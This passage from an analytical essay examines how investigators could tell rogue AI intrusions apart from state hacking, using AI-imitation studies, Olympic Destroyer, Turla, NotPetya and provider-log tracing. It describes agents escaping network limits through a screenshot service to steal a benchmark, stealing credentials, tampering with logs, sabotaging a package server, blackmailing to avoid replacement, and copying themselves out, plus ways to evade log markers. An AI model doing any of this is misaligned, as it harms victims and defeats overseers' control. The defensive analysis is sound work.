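The study's own tables show that none of the three techniques was unique to agents playing one group. Agents playing APT41, APT44 and Lazarus also logged in with stolen hashes. An agent playing APT44 used the trick with the central server, and one playing APT28 captured passwords at login. The agent without an assigned group had used the first two techniques in a single run. An analyst who took any of the three as a group's signature could easily have named the wrong country.

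Balassone and colleagues write that a defender could not tell the groups apart because the imitation was "too generic". They reconcile this with their claim about fooling analysts by saying that the agents looked alike in the early stages but each came closer to the group it was imitating in the later ones. But if several groups also share the later techniques, a high match with one group is poor evidence that the imitation succeeded.

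### What a 71 per cent match is worth

Suppose an analyst finds 45 techniques in an intrusion, and 32 of them are in APT28's profile. That match, the 71 per cent in the table, is strong evidence that APT28 was responsible only if other intruders would rarely score as highly.

As an invented example, suppose that 80 out of 100 real APT28 intrusions would score at least 70 per cent, and that the analyst starts by thinking APT28 and an AI with no group to imitate equally likely. If only 5 out of 100 such AI intrusions would score that high, a 71 per cent match raises the chance that APT28 is responsible to 80/(80 + 5), or 94 per cent. If 60 out of 100 AI intrusions would, the chance rises only to 80/(80 + 60), or 57 per cent. If there is also a third suspect, another state's group that would score that high in 70 cases out of 100, and all three are equally likely at the start, the same 71 per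 cent match with the AI figure still at 60 puts the chance that it was APT28 at 80/(80 + 60 + 70), or 38 per cent.

Balassone and colleagues told every agent to imitate a group and report each agent's match only with that group. They therefore don't show how closely an agent with no assigned group would match one, or how closely the agents matched other groups. Their appendix does allow a rough comparison between APT29, a Russian intelligence service, and APT41, a Chinese group. About 25 of the 33 techniques that matched APT29's profile are also on the list for APT41. The agents imitating APT29 would therefore have matched APT41 at about 25 out of 41, or 61 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the agents told to imitate APT41.

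The agent in the earlier study is a rough stand-in for an AI with no group to imitate. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom also worked on *Synthetic APTs*, used the same model on the same kind of company network. With no defender present, their agent took over 11 of the 13 computers it discovered in just over four hours. They list seven techniques for the main steps of that attack. The later study's list for APT28 includes six of them, and its list for APT41 includes all seven.

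A list of seven main steps is too short to give a reliable percentage, and a fuller list would probably include more techniques that belong to neither group. The agent was also not entirely unguided, because its instructions told it to act as an advanced intruder. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the 71 per cent would have appeared without any mention of APT28.

Balassone and colleagues' scoring method also favours high scores. They counted a technique as part of a group's profile if software the group uses can perform it, which broadens the profiles. The score ignores techniques that the group usually uses but the intruder did not. An intruder that only scanned a network, listed its services and guessed passwords would match APT41 at 100 per cent, since all three techniques are in the profile. Of the techniques in their group's profile that the test networks allowed, the agents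 used between 4 and 34 per cent.

There are other reasons for caution. The same model that carried out the attacks also read the logs and labelled the techniques. A person checked its work, but the logs may well have revealed which group the agent was imitating. All the attacks used Opus 4.6, so some of the convergence may be specific to that model. A preliminary test with different agent software gave similar results for APT28 and APT29 only.

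The team also has a commercial interest, although its paper declares none. Most of its members work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and the alias2-mini model. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the test networks. Both companies benefit if customers believe that AI attackers can pass for state hackers. But Balassone and colleagues also published the results that count against their main claim.

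Better models will probably imitate groups more convincingly. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and Anthropic has since described Russian-linked hackers using agents to rebuild their malware, so the lack of custom malware in the experiment may soon be out of date. The missing comparison with an AI that isn't imitating any group would matter just as much with a better model, because a more capable AI might use more of the techniques in the groups' profiles even without trying to imitate them.

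### Olympic Destroyer

States were framing one another long before they had AI agents. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It took down the Games' website, which kept spectators from printing their tickets, and cut off reporters' wireless connection.

Analysts soon had several suspects. According to Talos, the security research group of the American company Cisco, the malware looked for a file with a name similar to one the Lazarus Group had used in the Bangladesh bank theft. Its file-wiping component erased only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as a Lazarus program did. The security company Intezer found that 18.5 per cent of the code matched a tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. Intezer also found a function for creating encryption keys that only APT10, another Chinese group, was known to have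 used.

Talos explained why most of this was weak evidence. APT3's tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. The file names and the wiping method had appeared in published reports, so anyone could have copied them. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* similarly found small overlaps with so many unrelated groups that they did not help identify the attacker. These doubts were enough to stop a careful analyst from naming North Korea or China, but did not show that anyone had planted the clues.

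Kaspersky's analysts found the proof and published it on Securelist, the company's research site. Programs built with Microsoft's tools usually contain a Rich header, a hidden record of the tools used to build them. The header in the wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus program, which seemed to show that the same people had built both. But the header listed a version of the tools from the 1990s, while the code could only have come from the 2010 version. The attackers had copied the header from the Lazarus program.

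The attackers also mistakenly left the genuine header on another copy of the wiping program, which somebody uploaded from France on the day of the attack. They appear to have built this copy in a hurry after striking hotels in Pyeongchang. Kaspersky's analysts had noticed the link to Lazarus within four days of the attack, but thought it "too good to be true" and kept quiet until they had checked it. According to ITPro's *Kaspersky*, they looked more closely partly because the motives and tactics did not fit Lazarus.

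Exposing the forgery removed that piece of evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the culprit. SecurityWeek reported that Kaspersky had also found signs of APT28. In 2020 US prosecutors charged officers of a different Russian military intelligence unit, Sandworm, the group called APT44 in the AI experiment.

### Turla's use of Iranian tools

Turla, a group with suspected links to Russia's Federal Security Service, stole real Iranian tools and used servers that Iranian hackers had set up. This was harder to detect because there was no forged header to find.

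Analysts misunderstood this in two ways. In 2017 and 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published warnings about two spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus, that it had seen Turla use. The NCSC and the US National Security Agency then reported in *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) that the tools were very likely Iranian. According to Computer Weekly, some of Turla's attacks had also looked Iranian to investigators.

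The agencies corrected this impression by comparing many victims. Some had both the Iranian tools and Snake, one of Turla's own programs. In several cases, a tool had been installed from an internet address linked to Iranian hackers, and Turla's servers had connected to the tool later. A log recovered from one victim showed Turla scanning more than 3,500 addresses for Iranian back doors. A group that had installed the back doors itself, or was working with those who had, would not have needed to search for them. The NCSC concluded that the Iranians almost certainly did not know what Turla was doing.

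This took two years, although the security company Symantec had spotted part of it earlier. SecurityWeek reports that Symantec described Turla's use of an Iranian group's servers as a probable hostile takeover a few months before the advisory.

### Which corrections would still work against an AI

Kaspersky's method could catch an AI that made a mistake while deliberately imitating a group. Such mistakes are plausible because AI agents invent things and contradict themselves. But the method only detects forgery, so it would find nothing wrong if an AI resembled a group because both used the same public tools. Analysts who had learned from Olympic Destroyer might check for planted evidence, find none, and become more confident in the wrong attribution.

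The method that exposed Turla works even if no one forged anything. Logs can show who installed a back door and who used it later, whether the second intruder is a person or an AI. Investigators may need this method because an AI could end up in Turla's position by accident. In the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an agent attacking the hospital and government network also broke into machines belonging to the simulated attackers who had been there before. In the later experiment, the instructions for that network put the attackers' machines off limits.

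The agents at Hugging Face used whatever credentials they found. Similar agents might also use a poorly protected back door left by Iranian spies if they came across one. The victim would then see commands arriving through real Iranian malware. Turla needed encryption keys to use the Iranian tools, so an AI couldn't use better-protected back doors unless it found the keys too.

Even careful analysis of logs might only show that the Iranians weren't responsible, without identifying who was. The NCSC could name Turla because it already knew some of Turla's servers and software. A rogue AI working through other people's machines may have no past activity of its own for investigators to recognise.

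Missing evidence can also help investigators recognize an imitation. If the techniques match a group that normally uses its own malware and servers, and investigators find neither, they should give the match little weight. This test would have counted against all five imitations in the experiment. It will become less reliable as states let AI write disposable malware for each operation, because a real intrusion by the group might then lack its familiar malware too.

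Kaspersky rebuilt nearly the same wiping program with the 2010 tools to see what a genuine header would look like. Analysts could also run a similar test for techniques by letting several AI models attack a copy of the victim's network, without telling them to imitate anyone, and comparing the results with the suspect group's profile. If the models matched the profile about as well as the real intruder did, the match would be weak evidence that the group was responsible. An attack on a copy might take hours, as it did on the test network, which is quick enough to be useful in a crisis.

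Analysts would need a fairly accurate copy of the network, and they might not have the right model if the intruder ran on an unreleased one, as at Hugging Face. The comparison also could not show whether anyone had ordered the intrusion, because a government's agents could run on the same model. Talos warned in 2018 that a country could point to analysts' mistakes to deny an attack. A government caught using AI agents could likewise falsely claim that they had escaped from a test, and their techniques alone would not disprove this.

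## Targets, motives and missing demands

If a government falsely claimed that its AI agents had escaped from a test, its story would have to fit the victims the agents chose and the files they took. Intelligence services and criminals have had their own reasons for doing most of the things that might seem strangest about a rogue AI's intrusions, such as attacking pointless targets with great skill and asking for nothing in return.

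### An intruder that asks for nothing

An intruder that stays silent is less likely to be an extortionist, who has to contact the victim, or an activist, who wants publicity. Spies usually stay silent, and so do states that pre-position themselves in a network for a later conflict. The known rogue AIs also had nothing to demand.

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals carry out 60 of every 100 intrusions, activists 10, states 25 and rogue AIs 5. The criminals stay silent in 12 of their cases, the activists in 3, and the states and AIs in all of theirs. If an analyst knows only that the intruder was silent, there are 45 possible intrusions, and states carried out 25 of them. The chance that a state did it therefore rises from 25 to 56 per cent. The chance of a rogue AI also rises, from 5 to 11 per cent, but a state remains five times as likely.

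The lack of a ransom demand doesn't rule out crime. Extortionists usually copy or lock files before they write to the victim, so a defender who shuts them out early may never receive a demand. When Hugging Face published its first notice, a demand could still have been on its way. Other criminals never contact the victim, and instead sell stolen passwords or secretly use the victim's computers to make money.

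Schneier on Security compares the Hugging Face intrusion with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. The worm copied itself onto thousands of machines, disrupting universities and military sites, and demanded nothing. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had released it from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. When he realised what it was doing, he asked a friend to send out an anonymous apology with instructions for stopping it. By contrast, none of OpenAI's agents alerted a human.

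A demand would not prove that a person was behind an intrusion, either. In laboratory tests that Anthropic published in 2025, nearly all the models tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. An AI that needed money might also demand a ransom, as a gang would.

### NotPetya's false ransom note

On 27 June 2017, malware now known as NotPetya spread through Ukraine and then around the world. It locked computers and demanded $300 in bitcoin from each victim, so at first it looked like the work of criminals. Within about a day, researchers found that paying could not have helped. The malware showed each victim an "installation key" that the attackers would supposedly use to unlock the files, but it had generated the key at random, so the key contained nothing that could unlock them. Victims were also supposed to write to a single email address, which the provider blocked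 on the day of the attack.

The NotPetya attackers got in through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many businesses used for their taxes. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and in 2020 the United States charged Sandworm's officers over both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer.

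NotPetya showed analysts that it is useful to check whether an intruder demanding a ransom can actually unlock the files. If victims who pay get their files back, extortion is the natural explanation, but if the intruder can't restore them, the demand may be a disguise. However, criminals also write faulty software, and a rogue AI might copy a ransom note from a published report without building any means of unlocking the files. An analyst who remembered NotPetya could mistake the AI's note for a state's deception.

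The case also made it easier to blame a state whether or not the intruder makes demands. A lack of demands is consistent with espionage, and a ransom note may be a cover for sabotage. An analyst who accepts both explanations too readily can no longer use the presence or absence of demands as evidence of who is responsible.

### Great skill and a trivial aim

A "capability-goal mismatch" occurs when an intruder uses great skill for a trivial purpose. Bollinger and colleagues give this sign their highest rating, both for how easily analysts could detect it and for how much it would reveal. The cybersecurity practitioner they interviewed explained it with a scale developed by RAND, an American research institute. The scale runs from an amateur with up to $1,000 and several days to a leading state's most important operations, which may use 1,000 people and $1 billion. The practitioner expected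 a rogue AI to work at the top level while pursuing something insignificant.

The practitioner also said that human attackers have limited time and energy, so they do only as much as they need to. To disguise a program, a person might scramble one function and rename a few variables, while an AI might scramble the entire program. The AI safety researcher added that a highly sophisticated attack on a barely defended target would be suspicious.

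The clearest real example is the theft of answers to a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems. OpenAI describes how one of its agents got around the limits on its internet access. The agent packed a small web page into a very long web address and gave the address to a public service that takes screenshots of websites. The service's browser ran the page's code, which used a stolen key to request data from Hugging Face. The agent then read the data, which included cloud-storage credentials, from the screenshot's pixels.

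OpenAI's agents also exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in the company's own package server during June and July, to do better in a test. Human intruders tend to save such flaws for important targets, because defenders will fix them once discovered.

The mismatch between skill and goal is obvious from the agents' transcripts, but Hugging Face didn't have them. It could see that the intruders had run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, and had taken source code and the keys to its internal systems, none of which looks trivial. The threat-modelling researcher whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that analysts can observe behaviour but cannot detect goals. If so, analysts can't use the mismatch until they have guessed the goal, which is a large part of what they are trying to find out.

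The agents had wide access, but the only customer content they opened was the five datasets that seemed to concern hacking tests. A spy or a thief would probably have looked at more, so this is decent evidence of a narrow aim. However, an analyst could suppose that Hugging Face interrupted the intruders before they reached what they wanted.

AI is also making highly skilled intrusions with trivial aims more common among people, since some of those who gain a large team's skills will use them for petty purposes. Such an intrusion may therefore point to an AI, but it doesn't show that the AI acted without human direction.

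The threat researcher also warned that a rogue AI's goals might be so alien that defenders would not think to look for their effects. So far the goals have been mundane, such as a better test score, a council's committee calendar or figures on medical spending. Any office worker might want the last two, but breaking into a computer system to get them was strange.

### Why a state might want an unimportant target

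States often attack organisations that seem to have nothing worth stealing, partly because an unimportant machine can serve as a stepping stone. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Microsoft publicly identified in 2023, sends its traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices. OpenAI's agents used the Modal customer's machine in a similar way. They used a stolen credential to enrol it in Hugging Face's virtual private network, which is meant to admit only trusted machines, and so got past the protections around Hugging Face's source code.

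An intruder may also attack a minor supplier to reach its customers, as the creators of NotPetya did with M.E.Doc. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and submitted the change for inclusion. This set off the company's automated build system, which ran code the agents had added to contact an outside address. The change never became part of a release, and Hugging Face found no tampering in its published software. A state trying to infect Hugging Face's users might have started much the same way.

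Inside OpenAI, an agent went further and replaced the package server's stored copy of a trusted piece of test software with its own version. An outside observer would have called this supply-chain sabotage, but the agent was trying to complete a test that required it to attack a particular machine. Loading the altered version on that machine would have given the agent control of it and let the agent complete the task. OpenAI found no sign that any machine had loaded the altered version.

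Rehearsal is an even more flexible explanation, because a practice target needs no value and almost any pointless or failed intrusion could be practice. Mend.io's analysts considered preparation for a later campaign when they tried to explain the RubyGems packages. The explanation is useful only if the analyst predicts where the same methods should appear next, and then checks.

The best-documented reason is pre-positioning. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. One victim was the electricity and water utility in Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts, which the FBI alerted in November 2023. Dragos, an industrial security company, found that the intruders had been inside for more than 300 days and had sought information about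 the grid's layout and operation.

The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, partly because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying. Skilled intruders had broken into places with few secrets, a mismatch close to the one that Bollinger and colleagues treat as a sign of a rogue AI. In this case the agencies attributed the intrusions to a state, and they had years of other evidence to support that conclusion.

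Suppose somebody asks an AI agent to estimate electricity demand in New England, and it breaks into Littleton's utility to get the figures, much as OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. The utility discovers a skilled intruder that has taken data about the grid and made no demands. An American analyst would think of Volt Typhoon, and would be right to check. The length of the intrusion might distinguish the agent from Volt Typhoon, but not if the utility caught it on the first day.

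### If a state's own AI escaped

Some rogue AIs might choose the same targets a state would. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that governments will build autonomous cyber weapons and aim them mainly at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilian services is a powerful way to coerce another country. A government could also deter attacks by setting such a weapon to retaliate even if an enemy had killed its leaders or cut it off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar expect states to deploy these weapons before fully testing them.

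If such a weapon escaped and attacked a rival's power grid, its choice of target would point to the state that built it. Investigators would see nothing odd in the target to suggest that the government had not ordered the attack.

Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this kind, and they base their argument about its targets on what states would gain. States spy far more often than they sabotage, so many of their agents may instead be built to steal documents. If one of those agents escaped, its intrusions would look like espionage.

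If Chinese companies reported the same intruder as American ones, China would seem a less likely culprit. Victims on both sides would be reasonable evidence against a carefully targeted operation, but they wouldn't prove that the intruder was an escaped AI, because a state's weapon can also harm its owner. Russia's NotPetya malware, for example, hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company.

### Cheating at a task or seeking resources

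Some features that people expect in a rogue AI belong to a kind that investigators have not yet encountered. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who denied that the agent had run amok and said, "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." METR's findings about the scorer support this, and the agents also tried to tamper with logs to get their cheating accepted.

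The agents' treatment of one another is further evidence that they did not mainly want to survive or gain power. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) describes an agent that was running out of computing budget and passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources. Other agents, particularly those near the end of their runs, agreed to experiments that could ruin their own chances in the test but might help the group. One reasoned that the sacrifice was "rational" because its own prospects were already close to nothing. An AI with those priorities would have been more likely to look for extra computing for itself.

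An AI that is cheating at a task breaks into whatever systems it thinks hold the answer. Its victims may be in different industries and countries, but what it takes from them should concern one subject. An AI that seeks resources would choose victims with processors, money or passwords it could use, and would mostly ignore their documents. Unlike an agent with a finite task, it would also have no obvious reason to stop.

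An AI may steal the same things to complete a task as it would to establish itself independently. Many of OpenAI's agents sought credentials and shared infrastructure as well as answers, because these helped them cheat. Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency only because it needed a phone number. A single theft of a password or a small payment is therefore weak evidence that an AI is trying to establish itself independently. Repeated thefts unrelated to any task would be much stronger evidence.

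### What an AI without an owner would need

In the intrusions known so far, a developer or tester paid for the computers that ran the AI. An AI that had left its owner would have to find its own computers to run on.

A large downloadable model is roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, whereas the main WannaCry program was less than 4 megabytes. Copying 800 gigabytes at one gigabit a second would take nearly two hours. The model also needs powerful processors, so it could not easily hide in a victim's office network as ordinary malware does. It would more likely run elsewhere and send commands to a small program on the victim's machine.

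Bollinger and colleagues invent a scenario in which a "power-seeking agent" starts inside an AI company and learns that the company may modify it or shut it down. It asks for extra computing through requests that look legitimate, then uses stolen credentials to copy itself to outside cloud services. It pays for more computing with the rewards companies offer for finding and reporting software flaws. Bollinger and colleagues note that another agent might not need to copy itself, because it could buy access to a commercial model under a false name.

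Renting computing from a large cloud company usually involves identity checks. Smaller marketplaces accept cryptocurrency and run fewer checks, but they have less capacity. An AI that is good at hacking may find it easiest to steal the password to someone else's cloud account. It would take whichever accounts had exposed passwords, regardless of who owned them.

A rogue AI's need for money would make it resemble North Korea, since it might also try to steal cryptocurrency and work remote jobs under false identities. North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. They laundered $160 million of the Bybit money within 48 hours. North Korean workers have used AI tools to get and perform remote jobs at more than 320 companies.

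A rogue AI might steal cryptocurrency for the same reason North Korea does. Sanctions keep North Korea out of much of the banking system, and an AI can't open a bank account because banks accept only people and registered organisations. But anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing identification. If an unknown, highly skilled intruder emptied an exchange, North Korea would be an obvious suspect because of its long record of such thefts.

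Investigators might learn more from how the thief spent the money. North Korea has to convert cryptocurrency into money its government can use, while an AI's largest expense would be computing, and it could pay some providers directly in cryptocurrency. Many cryptocurrency payments appear in public records, so investigators can sometimes trace them. Payments to computing providers would suggest an AI, but a criminal or a state that runs AI agents also pays for computing.

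An AI that stole computing power would look more like an ordinary criminal than a rival state. In "cryptojacking", criminals break into cloud accounts and mine cryptocurrency on the processors, leaving the victim to pay the bill. Others use stolen accounts to run AI models. A rogue AI could cause the same sudden rise in processor use, and Alibaba's ROME has already diverted processors to mining. A cloud customer who noticed would probably blame a criminal and change the password.

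Whom investigators wrongly blamed would therefore depend on the AI's target. They would be most likely to blame criminals for stolen computing power, North Korea for a large cryptocurrency theft, and China or Russia for an intrusion at a utility. In the table, "weakens" means that a feature makes an explanation less likely without ruling it out.

| Feature | Explanations it weakens | Explanations it leaves standing |
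|---|---|---|
| No demand and no public claim | Extortion, hacktivism | Espionage, pre-positioning, quiet crime, either kind of rogue AI |
| A ransom demand that cannot work | Competent extortion | State sabotage in disguise, a criminal's mistake, a rogue AI's mistake |
| Great skill, apparently trivial aim | Unaided amateurs, ordinary profit-seeking crime | A state using the victim as a route or rehearsal, anyone directing an AI, an AI cheating at a task |
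| Stolen files on one narrow subject, valuable files ignored | Extortion, broad espionage, an AI seeking resources | A spy or thief with a specific assignment, an AI cheating at a task |
| Long, quiet access to a small utility | Extortion, hacktivism, an AI with a short task | Pre-positioning, an escaped military AI, an AI with an open-ended task |
| Large theft of cryptocurrency | Hacktivism, pre-positioning, an AI cheating at a task | North Korea, other criminals, an AI seeking resources |
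| Stolen computing used to run an AI model | Ordinary cryptomining, hacktivism | Criminals using or reselling the access, a state hiding its AI agents, an AI seeking resources |
| Victims on both sides of a rivalry | A carefully targeted state operation | Crime, a state weapon that spread too far, either kind of rogue AI |

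## What the AI's developer and host can prove

An AI intruder's instructions usually exist in writing, often alongside its reasoning and every command it chose. Human spies seldom leave such complete records. But the organisation that holds the AI's records may itself be suspected of the intrusion.

### From a log entry to a named account

A victim's log might show that a computer at a certain IP address copied a file of passwords at 02:14:07 UTC. In the simplest case, investigators can trace that entry to a named account in five steps.

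1. The IP address belongs to a cloud company, whose records show which customer was renting it at 02:14.
2. That customer's machine holds the agent harness and perhaps its logs. Bollinger and colleagues describe the trace files that many businesses have their agents keep, which can include the reasoning, the inputs and outputs, and each use of a tool.
3. The harness sent requests to an inference provider, using a key that identifies a customer's account.
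4. The provider searches that account and finds the session in which the model wrote the copying command, just before 02:14:07. The passwords appear in the next text the harness sent to the model.
5. Registration and payment details connect the account to a person or company.

The fourth step is the most convincing because the victim and the provider independently recorded the same command at the same moment. It also gives investigators the session's instructions.

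Billing records show who paid, but may not reveal that anything was wrong. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (fragments of words) a day, costing about $75. Seven hundred such agents, roughly the number that attacked Hugging Face, would cost more than $50,000 a day. That would stand out on a small customer's bill, but a developer running its own models receives no bill.

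Any of these steps can fail. The address may belong to another victim, as it did at Hugging Face. The key may be stolen, which makes the account's owner a victim too, though the provider may still have the intruder's instructions. Some providers let business customers switch off logging altogether. Investigators also need each company's cooperation or a legal order, often in several countries.

Even complete logs prove guilt more easily than innocence. An instruction to steal a ministry's missile files would prove guilt, but a harmless-looking instruction would not prove innocence, because orders can be disguised, as when the Chinese group in the 2025 campaign presented its orders to Claude as small defensive tests. A provider would have to study everything the account did over weeks to tell such an operation from a real test that went wrong. The best way to clear a rival is to find the AI's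 actual owner somewhere else.

### Marking an agent's trail

The five steps are slow, and they stop at the first company that refuses to help. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shortcut that skips the machines in between. It relies on the provider's logs, which contain text from the victim's network because an agent sends much of what it reads to its model.

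An authorised body, such as the police, plants a marker where the agent will read it. The marker might be an unusual file name or a reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19. The investigators record when the agent reads it, for example with a decoy file that raises an alert when opened. They send the marker and a short time window to every participating provider. Each provider searches the text its models received in that window and identifies the matching sessions, without showing investigators anyone else's conversations.

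The agents can sometimes be identified after an intrusion. According to Chocron and colleagues, any long passage of the agent's input can serve as a marker if it is unique within the time window. A victim could therefore use something the intruder has already read, such as a stolen password that the victim has since replaced. OpenAI and Hugging Face found their connection in much the same way, by comparing credentials.

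An exact marker works only if it reaches the model unchanged. In the tests, the researchers recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every random identifier they planted in a hacking exercise. But a harness may summarise a page before the model sees it, and a cautious operator can rewrite all incoming text. An agent may also write a program that copies files without the model reading them.

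To find operators who try to evade the search, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content as markers, such as a page's layout and purpose or a caller's mood. Any one property appears in many sessions, so the investigators choose a secret combination of *k* properties, and the provider reports a match if it finds at least *m* of them. In the table's results, which are for five planted properties, the provider needed to find four in web pages and hacking exercises and three in conversations.

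| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible properties but not which ones the investigators chose. Rewriting to evade detection also removes information the agent needs. In separate runs with six planted properties, it reduced the share of hacking exercises the agent solved from 39 to 17 per cent.

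The false matches are a bigger problem for attribution between states. If a provider had 10,000 similar hacking sessions in the time window, a rate of 3.6 per cent would produce about 360 innocent matches alongside the real one. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a shortlist for review, and it could not support an accusation by itself. The hacking figures are also rough because they come from 15 custom-built challenges and only 150 unmarked sessions, and the marked sessions were longer, which may have made them easier to detect. The researchers used their own systems and did not search a commercial provider's logs.

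The method suits a rogue AI better than one run by a spy, since a company that has lost control of a test has no reason to filter out markers. An exact marker might have identified OpenAI's agents within hours if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts. But if every provider searches and finds nothing, investigators can't conclude that a state is responsible, because the agent may be running on private computers, which Chocron and colleagues exclude from their method. They also assume that the provider is honest and keeps the logs, but a provider protecting its own government might lie or not keep them.

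### Can anyone watch the model providers?

Bollinger and colleagues argue that powerful AIs' need for specialised hardware is a weakness that no precaution can entirely remove. A cybersecurity director told them that the most capable models need at least eight to sixteen specialised processors, and some designs need 72 or more. Few companies run such systems, so an agent that depends on one of these models must send each step of its reasoning to one of those companies. The director called watching traffic to them "the single most reliable detection strategy available today."

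An outside observer would see which provider a machine contacted, when, and how much encrypted data it sent. That could help show that an AI was involved, but not what anyone had asked it to do. Bollinger and colleagues note that ordinary software developers now produce so much of this traffic that volume alone is a poor signal.

The known cases only partly support the argument. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the models itself, so someone looking for an outside customer's traffic would have found nothing, but OpenAI had the transcripts. The fact that a few companies hold most of the powerful models is therefore more useful for finding records after an attack than for detecting one from network traffic.

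Open-weight models weaken even that advantage, because they can run without a provider. A software engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues called models that run on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 "really not that smart". But Chocron and colleagues built their hacking agent on Qwen 3.5-9B, which fits on a single graphics card, and it solved 46 per cent of their unmarked challenges. Those were exercises of adjusted difficulty, far easier than breaking into a defence ministry's network. Still, many of the known rogue intrusions relied on weak passwords and exposed credentials, and exploiting those may not require the best model.

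A thief who stole a leading company's model weights, the files that make up the trained model, would have a stronger model and no provider keeping logs. Running it would still take a large group of processors. If the thief, or an AI that had copied itself, rented them, the cloud company would know who was paying and how heavily the processors were being used, but probably not what the model was doing. If the processors were hijacked, the payment records would lead to another victim.

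The providers are also in more than one country. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology news site, reports that Chinese models were processing about three times as many tokens as American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. A year earlier, American models had 76 per cent of the use there. These figures cover only one marketplace, and they don't show where the models ran, since an American company can host a Chinese model. Still, an American agency that could search every American provider would miss an agent whose model ran in China, where it would most need to look.

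| Where the model runs | Who may have its instructions | What could mislead investigators |
|---|---|---|
| With a provider, on the operator's account | Provider and operator | Logging switched off, or instructions that hide the purpose |
| With a provider, on a stolen account | Provider | The account belongs to another victim |
| On the developer's own computers | Developer | The developer may not have searched |
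| On rented or hijacked processors | The operator, if there is one; files left on the machines | Payment records may identify only a victim |
| In a secret government laboratory | The government | Outsiders see only what it releases |

### Developers who don't know or don't tell

Anthropic had the records of its January intrusion for about seven months before it found them. A developer that suspects nothing has no reason to keep logs it normally deletes, so an early request to preserve them would help.

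A developer that does find the intrusion has reasons to keep quiet, including lawsuits, regulators and lost customers. One practitioner interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues considered it "deeply unlikely" that AI companies would share safety data voluntarily, and saw regulation as the only realistic remedy. The disclosures of July 2026, which came after the interviews, suggest that this was too pessimistic, although Google kept quiet until a newspaper asked.

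These companies had outsiders to push them, but a secret government laboratory might run its own model on its own computers, with no customers, outside provider or journalists asking questions. Its records could prove that an intrusion was an accident, but releasing them would reveal the laboratory, its methods and possibly the weaknesses it was studying. Staff might also hide the escape from their superiors, who would then believe their own denials.

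### When the AI escaped in the rival's own country

Investigators might correctly trace the AI to a laboratory in the country they already suspected. They would then know where the AI came from, but not whether the government had ordered the intrusion.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) separates these questions into levels, and an answer at one level does not settle the next. At the technical level, investigators use code, servers and timing to judge which state's system acted. At the operational level, they ask who deployed the system, which requires a record of the unit or commander who set it running and the limits they gave it. At the command level, they ask who commanded the deployment and whether that person knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out.

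By this standard, outsiders know little about even famous attacks. Malik and colleagues consider NotPetya's technical link to Russia resolved, partly because it shared code with earlier Sandworm operations. But they find no public record of who authorised malware that could spread far beyond Ukraine. For Stuxnet, the technical evidence is strong, but no public document identifies the unit that deployed it. Governments accuse one another without meeting this standard, as the United States did when it charged Sandworm's officers.

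The next table applies the three levels to intrusions that investigators might trace to the same country.

| Intrusion | Whose system acted | Who deployed it | Who commanded the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-directed AI operation | The state's | A state agency | The agency's commanders |
| Escape from a government laboratory | The state's | The laboratory, for a test | Nobody |
| Escape from a private company | The company's | The company, for a test or task | Nobody |
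| Foreign rogue AI using hijacked computers there | A foreign developer's | The foreign developer | Nobody |

The scheme needs a separate entry for intrusions that nobody commanded. Malik and colleagues mark the command level "undocumented" or "unresolvable" when public evidence is missing, so an escaped AI and a well-hidden state operation would get the same mark. Investigators should consider that nobody may have commanded an intrusion, but conclude this only with evidence, such as a record showing that the laboratory had approved a test and that the victim was outside the test's limits.

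The location of the computers used in an intrusion should not count for much on its own as evidence of who was responsible. Malik and colleagues cite the *Tallinn Manual*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. According to the manual, the fact that an operation came from a government's computers is "usually insufficient evidence" that the state was behind it.

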